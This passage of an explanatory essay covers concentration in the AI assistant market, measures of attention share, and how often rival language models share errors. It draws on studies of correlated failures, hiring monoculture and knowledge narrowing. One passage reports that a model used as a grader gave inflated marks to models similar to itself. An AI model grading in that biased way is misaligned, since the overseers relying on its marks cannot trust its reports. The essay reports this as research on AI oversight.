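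It also matters which rivals gained share. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* attributes Gemini's rise to products Google already owned, such as Search, Android and its office software. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini may therefore lose a source independent of Google, which already ran her searches. The shift away from ChatGPT may not last, either. Similarweb put ChatGPT at roughly 53% of website visits in May, so the 56.4% in September could be a partial recovery, though the two figures may cover different lists of sites. These shares also don't measure whether the growing rivals make the same mistakes.

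### From market share to attention share

Media regulators faced the same problem years ago. In *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat (2018) tried to measure how far a media owner could sway an election. The paper's 2015 working version cites HHIs of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, which would make all three markets unconcentrated. Yet most American voters got their news from only a few sources. Measuring concentration separately within each medium misses this, because it can't show that a person gets news from one channel and nowhere else.

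In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission tried to combine different media in a single index. It gave each medium a weight but treated all outlets within a medium as equal, so in New York the *Staten Island Advance* counted as much as the *New York Times*. A court struck the index down.

Prat calculates what fraction of each person's attention a source gets, then averages over everyone to find the source's attention share. If a person uses only one source, it gets all of her attention. If she uses four, each gets a quarter, unless there is data on how long she spends with each.

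Suppose 60 people out of 100 use only assistant A, and the other 40 split their attention equally between A and B. A reaches all 100 people and has 80% of their attention (60 plus half of 40). Now suppose all 100 split their attention equally among A, B and C. A still reaches everyone but has only a third of their attention. A regulator who asked people only whether they use A would get the same answer both times.

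Prat then works out what an owner could do with that attention. Suppose candidate X would win a share *s* of the votes if every source were honest. If the owner of a source with attention share *a* wants the other candidate to win and converts that share of the voters, X keeps only (1 − *a*) × *s*. With a third of the attention, the owner could force a tie even if X would otherwise have won 75% of the vote, a lead of 50 percentage points. In general, the largest lead the owner could overcome is *a*/(1 − *a*), which is the simplest form of Prat's power index. The index reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* is one half, so an owner with 80% of the attention could elect anybody.

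The index is an upper limit on power because its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the owner cares only about the election, that voters believe what they are told and never leave a slanted source, and that other outlets don't respond. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, suppose instead that only a share *ν* of voters are naive, which changes the formula to *νa*/(1 − *νa*). If a quarter of voters are naive, an owner with 80% of the attention could overcome a lead of 25 points, and one with a third could overcome about 9.

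The simple formula also assumes that each voter remembers only one item of news. Prat shows that the ceiling can be higher when some voters remember many, because a source that supplies a quarter of a well-informed voter's news can still decide her vote if the rest is evenly balanced. In his 2012 US data, the higher ceiling was about twice the simple one, but the ranking of the companies barely changed. News Corp, which owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, ranked first. On the simple formula, it could have overcome a lead of 22 points, enough to reverse almost any US presidential election. When Prat assumed, from studies of real elections, that 91% of voters were immune, News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

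Using a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, Kennedy and Prat found that the most powerful media organisation had an attention share of about 12% in the average country. The BBC had the highest share, at 34%. They also found that a high-income man with a graduate degree typically followed about twice as many sources as a low-income woman without a degree, so an average can hide a group that depends heavily on one source.

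ChatGPT's 46.4% can't be compared with the BBC's 34%, because it is a share of assistant use and not of everything people read, watch and ask. If assistants supplied 20% of a country's information and ChatGPT had 70% of that, its attention share would be 14%, slightly more than the leading outlet had in the average country in 2017. Nobody can estimate assistants' share of a country's information with much confidence. In March 2026 Graphite put AI use at 56% of the size of search worldwide, but it said in a later report that it "can no longer reliably compare" AI with search engines, because it can't tell how much people use Google's Android app for searching. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. A survey that asked the same people about television, newspapers, search and assistants would be much more useful than either estimate.

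Such a survey would have to decide whether the assistant or the BBC counts as the source when an assistant summarises a BBC article. Prat had a similar problem with Google News and counted it as a source in its own right, while noting that this might overstate its power. Counting an assistant as a source is easier to justify because it writes the text itself, but it would be sensible to calculate the shares both ways.

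Most users of assistants resemble the 60 people in the example more than the 40. Apptopia estimates that over 80% of users actively use just one chatbot and 10% use two. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44% of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. Including smaller chatbots, the figures add up to 116% of adults. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the average user has tried more than two. People seem to try several assistants and settle on one, which leaves them with nothing to compare it with from day to day.

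Regulators could use attention share when they review mergers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat supports a separate plurality review whenever the merged company's attention share would pass a set threshold. His example is 21st Century Fox's 2017 attempt to buy the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission found no threat to competition, but British authorities examined the deal's effect on news plurality.

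### Looking beneath the brand

Every figure so far counts assistants by brand, but each assistant also depends on a model, the cloud computing that runs the model and the sources it uses. A regulator can calculate companies' shares of each of these too. One company may have a modest share of assistants and a much larger share of models.

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own. EMARKETER expects Apple's new Siri to work inside the camera, messaging and calendar apps on billions of devices. A survey would record Siri and Gemini as rivals. If Siri had 10% of users and Gemini 25%, they would add 725 to the HHI as two assistants but 1,225 as one model. Apple can train and filter its version, so Siri may well give different answers from Gemini. Until tests show how different, it would be unwise to count Siri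 as a full second opinion.

Open-weight models cause the opposite error. DeepSeek's website had 3.4% of visits in September, but other companies can run its published model under their own names, and Similarweb doesn't count those users as DeepSeek's. A ministry can more easily find out which model a product uses than an analytics firm can, because it can require each supplier to name the model and report any change.

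Cloud dependence creates a different risk. A fire or a legal order could take two unrelated models in the same data centre offline at once, even if they don't make the same mistakes about drug doses. A hospital that keeps a second assistant for emergencies would want it to run elsewhere.

The sources are the hardest layer to measure, because users seldom see them. Similarweb found citations in about 6.8% of American ChatGPT prompts in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. The rate was about 23% for travel and under 4% for professional services. Websites can also measure the dependence by tracking where their visitors come from. In July, ChatGPT sent 60% of the visitors who reached websites from AI assistants worldwide, Gemini 14% and Claude 10%. A publisher that relied on AI referrals would therefore depend mainly on OpenAI, though in the United States ordinary search still sent 49 times as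 many visitors as all the assistants combined.

### Inside one country or one school

An assistant's worldwide share may not match its share in any one country. By Graphite's count, the United States produces only 8.8% of traffic to the large assistants, so a global figure mostly reflects people elsewhere. Claude's share of American users had reached nearly 14% in May 2026, compared with about 10% worldwide. Use differs even more by age than by country. Pew found that 61% of Americans under 30 used ChatGPT, but only 19% of those 65 or over.

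Public contracts can produce much larger differences between local and worldwide concentration. In December 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok, xAI's assistant, into the country's public schools. Grok had 2.3% of website visits worldwide in September 2026. If every pupil in a school system used only Grok for homework, the HHI among those pupils would be 10,000, the maximum, but the worldwide index would hardly change. OpenAI announced a similar plan with Estonia in February 2025, to give older secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT made for education.

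A ministry that wants to know how dependent its schools are on an AI assistant should ask a sample of pupils what they used for last week's homework, because announcing that schools will get the assistant doesn't show how much pupils use it. Many of Chen and Yang's students never activated their free tool, and pupils who receive one assistant at school may well use another on their phones. Pupils also have teachers and textbooks. The ministry should count teachers who prepare lessons with the same assistant, since they are no longer a fully separate source.

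The contract matters as well. One school may sign with a single provider and still let teachers use a second assistant, while another may block every other assistant on its network. The ministry's records would list one supplier for each school, but only in the first could a pupil check an answer against another assistant during the lesson.

### How long it would take to leave

Market share does not measure how hard a system is to replace. Two offices may each get 80% of their answers from one assistant, but if one could replace it in a day and the other would need a year, the second depends on it far more.

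Individual users can switch quickly. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War in early 2026, US removals of the ChatGPT app peaked at roughly 200% above average in the week of 9–15 March. According to Huang, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, but not on any day since. Many people add an assistant rather than replace one, however. According to Apptopia, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent only 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month. Having two assistants lets these people compare them, but it doesn't show that they could easily do without ChatGPT.

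Institutions may have to switch AI systems when they hadn't planned to. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan had blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude. For an organisation in that position, the useful measure is how many working days it takes to get back to doing the same work to the same standard, and how much those days cost.

Suppose a benefits office sends 400 letters a day with an AI assistant's help and could write 150 without it. If a replacement takes 30 working days to approve, connect and test, the office will fall behind by 7,500 letters. If it can then manage 50 extra letters a day, it will need another 150 working days to catch up. An office with a second assistant already approved and tested might switch in two days and fall behind by 500 letters, which it would clear in ten days.

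Few offices know these numbers. They could find out by turning the assistant off for a day in a quiet week and writing down which work stopped. The staff should also check a sample of that day's letters, because an office that keeps up its pace but makes twice as many mistakes still depends on the assistant.

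## Testing whether rival systems fail independently

In the drug example, comparing two systems revealed 90 of the first one's 100 errors because the second made its mistakes independently. If the second system is still wrong on 100 of the 1,000 yes/no questions, but the first is also wrong on 60 of those, comparison reveals only 40 of the first system's errors.

Of the 920 answers on which the systems now agree, 60 are wrong. That is 6.5%, compared with 1.2% when their errors were independent. The staff could easily mistake this change for an improvement, because the systems now disagree on 80 questions instead of 180, which leaves less to check.

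A health service can test whether two AI systems fail independently by asking both of them questions with known answers. If their errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on only about 10 questions in 1,000, so if both are wrong on 60, their errors are correlated.

### What five systems are worth

The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation *ρ* (rho). Each system scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' scores. If each system has error rate *p* and they are wrong together on a share *q* of the questions, then *ρ* = (*q* − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²). It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the systems always fail together. In the example it is (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01), or 0.56.

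With *n* systems, take the average *ρ* over all the pairs. The effective number of systems, meaning how many independent ones would give the same protection, is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Five systems with a *ρ* of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent systems. The two in the drug example are equivalent to about 1.3. Adding more systems soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a *ρ* of 0.5, a thousand systems are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

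The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from ten people in one village than from ten strangers. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides their variance by *n*, but if the estimates are correlated, it divides the variance by the smaller effective number. The formula therefore suits an institution that averages several systems' answers and, more roughly, one that takes a majority vote among them. It works best when the systems are about equally accurate and every pair is about equally correlated.

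The formula can mislead when those conditions fail. Suppose three of five assistants are the same model under different brands and the other two are independent. The average *ρ* is 0.3, and the formula gives 2.3 independent systems. An office that knew about the copies could ignore two of them and have three independent systems. The value of *ρ* also depends on the questions used to measure it, so a figure from law exams is a poor guide to shared errors on drug doses.

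### Twenty-seven programs for one missile

Software engineers faced this problem forty years ago when they had separate teams write the same program and compared the outputs, hoping to make critical programs safer. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when the outputs of two programs differed. Neither arrangement would catch a mistake if both programs produced the same wrong output.

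In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make mistakes independently of one another. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

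Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. With failure rates that low, independent programs would almost never fail together in large groups, but on some tests eight failed at once. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the study's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

Knight and Leveson had suspected this because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were similar. So programs can share failures without any copying, because their programmers found the same thing difficult. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

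In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the original specification and admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

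Even so, voting helped a great deal. An average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The gain over the best program may be smaller, and an institution would normally try to buy the best. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent programs would give. Groups of three achieved 43% of it and groups of five 44%. When one model had written every program in a group, the figure fell below 30%. Mixing models therefore gives some real protection, but less than half of what it would give if the programs failed independently.

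### How often language models share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of language models' shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers collected by two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, against 13% at random. (The 60% here is the share of joint errors on which the models chose the same wrong answer. In the drug example, it was the share of one system's errors that the other repeated.)

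Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Examiners write some of them to catch a common misunderstanding, so two students who have never met might both choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline: how often other models pick the same wrong answer to the same question. This is a good way to find pairs that are unusually alike, but it subtracts the mistakes that all models share, which are the ones a regulator should worry about most.

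A few pairs of models in Kim and colleagues' data gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Two of Meta's Llama models, which are known to be related, matched on 97%. A regulator could use the same test to find likely copies without seeing inside either product. The test works better with questions that allow many wrong answers, since it is more suspicious for two systems to name the same obscure wrong city than for both to wrongly say yes. A high match rate would be a good reason to ask the suppliers where their models came from, though it wouldn't prove copying.

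Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent systems that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes/no questions, as in the original drug example. The two with overlapping errors agree on 92%. Their excess agreement is 10 points out of a possible 18, or 0.56, the same as *ρ*. In general,

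similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, makes two refinements. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so if one model gives 51% to yes and 49% to no, and another gives the reverse, they are scored as nearly alike.

They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with other developers' models in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even after allowing for company, size and design. This weakens the hope that better models will check each other better.

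Some of the pattern may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will seem to share an error, and this will happen more often with better models. Better models may also get only the hardest questions wrong, though Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

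### Results from 2026

More recent studies use tasks other than exam questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorted software packages.

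| Task | Systems | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Estimating quantities | 15 | 0.64–0.67 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Sorting software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |

The effective numbers for estimating and forecasting come from applying the formula to the published correlations. The estimating row uses measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, because the plain correlation was 0.83. An audit of that study's answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference.

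The last two rows probably overstate the problem. If forecasters all sensibly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they will all be "wrong" in the same direction, so bad luck alone can make their errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is some evidence that luck doesn't explain everything, but those people were answering different questions. The software figure is based on the models' outputs rather than their errors, so it appears to count agreement on right answers too.

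Kohli's test is the most thorough. If the nine models had erred independently, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said, so on ambiguous pairs an error may only mean a minority view. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people.

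Voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so an expert who looked into every disagreement could have recovered correct answers that were outvoted. Checking takes time, however, and in Kohli's test the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items.

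Many requests have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers were on average 71% to 82% similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar. They found that 20% to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's threshold of 0.8. After correcting for this, they still found a smaller effect. Neither study can measure shared errors, but models that produce the same few ideas may also leave out the same ones.

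### Where the shared errors come from

A shared base is the clearest cause of different systems making the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard picked the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same basic architecture, and about 7 points more often if they came from the same company.

But models from different companies don't necessarily fail independently. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each paired models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest similarity, at 0.60. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

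Shared training data is a likely reason, since several models may learn the same common mistake from the web. Developers may also train a model on another model's answers and so pass on its errors. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to say how much this contributes. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and machine-written text only as possible explanations. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer so that such copying wouldn't distort their results, but that doesn't exclude copying between companies.

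The later stages of training may add to the problem. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger link between accuracy and shared mistakes among models tuned to follow instructions. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. When Kohli asked his nine models to use it, their average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

The questions themselves can also make rival systems fail together, as Knight and Leveson's students found. A ministry can act on this cause. If two assistants misread the same ambiguous benefits rule, rewriting the rule may help more than buying a third assistant.

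### When the same people lose every time

A wrong answer about a drug is wrong for anyone who asks. When organisations use AI to choose among people, errors that the systems share may also lead every organisation to reject the same person.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each used before. This can happen without any unusual failure.

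Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cal 1. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own interviews rank the three correctly 80% of the time and put Ana last the other 20%, independently of the other firm's interviews. An algorithm puts Ana last only 10% of the time, but when it does, it does so for every firm that uses it.

If both firms interview, Ana goes without a job only when both overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (20% × 20%). If both use the algorithm, she goes without a job 10% of the time, because the second firm has the same ranking as the first. Both firms are worse off with the algorithm even though it is more accurate, since the average firm gets a hire worth 5.55 with it and 5.82 with interviews.

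Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm. A firm that switches to it while the other keeps interviewing averages 6.31, and the other falls to 5.51. The second firm can then raise its result to 5.55 by switching too. Both end up with the algorithm, though they would have done better if neither had adopted it.

The harm in this example depends on the kind of mistake the algorithm makes. If it sometimes ranked Cal first instead of putting Ana last, sharing it would do much less harm, because only one firm could hire Cal and the other would still get Ana. The size of the loss is also in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but leaves the question open for other models.

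Even a small total loss could fall on a few people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) coined the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They proposed that this is more common when decision-makers' systems share training data or models. In tests on standard datasets, sharing training data did make it worse, but the results for shared models were mixed. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) later studied commercial text, image and speech systems already in use, and found people whom every system misclassified. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

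Those studies predate the wide use of language models for screening. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models rated 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. Firms filling the same job each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. If 20 firms had picked at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interviews. When the firms used a range of models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job and rightly rejected. If every firm had used the same model, three-quarters would have got none, because all the firms would have chosen the same quarter.

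Sharing a model also had an advantage in the simulation. In a second version, each firm could hire only one person and kept making offers until it filled the post. Applicants who got jobs were then more likely to get one they wanted when all the firms used one model, because the top-ranked people had several offers to choose from. The firms did worst when they all used one model and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, which suggests that accuracy and variety both matter.

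Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. Using the same model is fairer to people who have no time to send 30 applications, but much worse for someone the model underrates, because applying elsewhere doesn't improve her chances. A labour regulator who audited each firm separately would not see her problem, because each firm rejected her only once.

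### When agreement means something

When similar models agree, they may only be sharing a mistake. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for regulators by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, warns that a shared mistake looks exactly like successful corroboration. The nine models in Kohli's study were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems and all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

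An institution can easily make the same mistake when it uses one model to mark another's work. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mark answers from two other models. It passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine models they used as markers, the models most similar to the marker got better marks than their accuracy could explain.

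However, models also agree more as they become more accurate. Two independent systems that are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of yes/no questions, so that level of agreement is not a sign of copying. Agreement between very accurate systems is also worth trusting, even if their errors overlap. Suppose each system in the drug example were wrong on only 10 questions in 1,000, and 6 of those were the same. They would agree on 992 answers, of which 6, or 0.6%, would be wrong.

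Most of that reliability comes from the systems' accuracy, though. A single system would be wrong on only 1% of the questions, so agreement from a second reduces the error rate by about two-fifths. If the errors had been independent, agreement would have reduced it by about 99%. A hospital can therefore rely on two very good systems for most purposes, but the systems' agreement isn't a reason to cancel its other checks.

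High accuracy also makes independence harder to measure. Kohli found that his estimate stabilized after about 200 questions, but his models were wrong on roughly a third of them. A system that is wrong 1% of the time makes only about two mistakes in 200 questions, far too few to compare with another system's. The hospital would need thousands of questions with known answers. These would preferably come from its own work, because the models may have seen public test questions in training.

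The health service can also check some of the answers on which the systems agree, which most offices would never think to do. A pharmacist checking a random 200 of its 920 agreed answers would find about 13 errors if the systems shared 60% of their mistakes, and two or three if they failed independently.

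## Measuring whether information and culture are narrowing

AI assistants can give only correct answers and still leave people knowing less than before. Suppose every assistant, asked how to heat a 1930 house, correctly recommends a heat pump and never mentions secondary glazing. A test for shared errors would miss this omission. Detecting it requires measuring the range of what the systems produce and comparing it with what people would otherwise have read.

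### Counting claims like species

The usual method comes from ecology, where biologists measure the diversity of a wood by counting the trees of each species. Researchers ask a system about one topic many times in different words, split each answer into separate claims, and group the claims that mean the same thing, treating each group as a species.

Counting the groups isn't enough, because a system may repeat one claim constantly and make nine others hardly ever. The Hill–Shannon index takes account of this. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group *i*, the index is

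exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Suppose three systems each produce 100 claims about heating an old house.

| System | How often each distinct claim appears | Distinct claims | Hill–Shannon index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 2.6 |
| C | 91, and nine others once each | 10 | 1.6 |

System C makes the largest number of distinct claims, but someone who asked it a few questions would mostly get the same claim. Its index of 1.6 means its output is less varied than that of a system that makes two claims equally often. A system with twice the index of another is effectively twice as varied.

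Comparisons of variety also depend on sample size. Nine of system C's 100 claims appeared only once, which suggests that about 9% of its further claims would be new. A sample of the same size from a more varied system would miss more of its claims, so equal-sized samples understate the difference in variety. Researchers correct for this by shrinking the samples until each covers about the same share of what its system would eventually produce.

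### Wider than before, narrower than a search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, since revised) used this method on 27 models from four families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), dating from late 2022 to 2025. The team, led from the University of Copenhagen, chose 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries, and asked about each one in 200 ways. This produced about 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. For comparison, the team took the top 40 Google results for each topic on 1 January 2026.

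Every model was less varied than the search results. GPT-5 came closest, with an average index of 2,621 against 3,110 for search, which makes it 15.7% less varied. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 18.7% is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The true gap may be larger than either figure because the search samples were less complete than the models' samples.

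The study compares the claims a whole population might come across through search and through GPT-5. A thousand people who search and click on different pages would together see more claims than a thousand people who ask GPT-5 the same thing in different words. The study doesn't show that one person learns more from a search than from GPT-5, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages of results. The index also doesn't account for whether claims are true, so a web page full of made-up claims would raise the score for search.

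Surprisingly, the study found that models have become more varied over time, which is evidence against the claim that AI output is steadily narrowing. Newer versions scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and its successors may have closed some of the remaining gap.

The average model scored about 940 when answering from memory, and about 657 points higher when it looked up web pages first. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same familiar claims. A ministry that buys the largest model available and turns off web search to save money may be choosing the option with the narrowest range of claims.

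Retrieval helped more with American topics than with those of many other countries, probably because the team searched from the United States. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries they could test, the models reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and for no country was the reverse true. The team asked its questions in English, so the result may not hold for someone who asks about Brazilian history in Portuguese.

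### How knowledge could collapse

These measurements cover what models produce today. The fear of knowledge collapse is about what happens when people and later models learn from that output. Models overrepresent common claims, people repeat those claims, and later models train on the repeated claims, so less common information becomes rarer with each cycle.

Suppose 10% of texts about old houses mention secondary glazing, and a model mentions it half as often as the texts it learned from. The model writes half of all new texts. People write the other half, and they mention secondary glazing as often as they now read about it. After one round 7.5% of texts mention it, after two rounds 5.6%, and after ten rounds 0.6%. If the people are instead builders who keep recommending it 10% of the time because they have seen it work, the share falls to about 6.7% and stays there. The outcome depends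 heavily on whether people keep learning from something other than the model.

The loop can continue without anyone retraining a model. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) points out that people can pass a model's phrases and ideas directly to one another. It cites estimates that AI processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and helped produce up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases by the end of that year. It also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that models can avoid collapse when their output is added to human writing instead of replacing it.

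Several models may resist the loop better than one. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own share and then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it equally again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they tested how well the models predicted real text they had set aside.

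A single model did best at the start, when it had all the original data, but its predictions soon got worse. It still had the best average over the first two or three rounds, but four models had the best average over all ten. Sixteen models began badly because each had so little data to learn from, and then improved. The best number of models kept rising when Hodel and West ran the experiment for twenty rounds. A single model declined more steeply when it was larger. Mixing 10% of the original text back in at every round helped, though less than using more models did.

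The experiment's models had at most 355 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model, and they started as identical copies that differed only in the text they received. The test also measured prediction, not how many distinct claims survived. The experiment supports the idea that models can slow the loss by learning from one another, provided they started from different material, but these limits mean it gives no reason to think that a country needs exactly four providers.

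### A hundred scientists with one adviser

Losing variety can be worth it if everyone moves to a better method. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study when this happens. In the simulation, 100 scientists work on the same problem, each with a method made up of 20 yes/no choices. In each round, a scientist can copy a more successful colleague, try a change alone, or ask an AI. The AI can advise on ten of the choices, and it always recommends what the most successful scientist at the time has chosen for those ten.

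The study varied how often the scientists asked the AI, how many of the 20 choices each scientist could explore unaided, and how far the ten choices the AI advised on depended on the other ten. In drug research, for example, the best way to analyse the data may depend on how the team recruited its patients, which the AI has no information about.

The scientists' methods were on average 25% less diverse than those in communities without AI. They progressed faster at first, whatever their expertise. Scientists who could explore only five choices themselves kept a small advantage to the end. For those who could explore fifteen, the early gains often turned into losses, because everyone settled on a good method before anyone had found a better one. When the scientists' choices and the AI's depended closely on each other, the AI's advice often didn't fit, and frequent use left the whole community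 worse off. Moderate use helped when the AI's part of the problem was largely independent.

If real organisations behave similarly, a shared adviser will help those with little expertise most and may cause expert ones a loss they never see. A research institute that looked only at its first year would record a success whether it had little expertise or a lot.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried an AI that took each scientist's other choices into account and recommended the single change that would help her most. It helped in many more situations, and when scientists used it sparingly, their methods stayed as diverse as before or became slightly more so. But this AI always identified the best change, which no real assistant does. Varying the advice by recommending the choices of a random scientist from the top tenth helped only when the problem could be split cleanly into separate parts.

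### Which ideas disappear

Variety might fall because a model has stopped producing nonsense, so researchers have to check what disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared two versions of models from eight open-weight families. The raw version had only learned to predict text, while the other had been trained further by its developer to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They asked the models for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. They collected 92,800 answers, including those from some commercial models and one specialised model.

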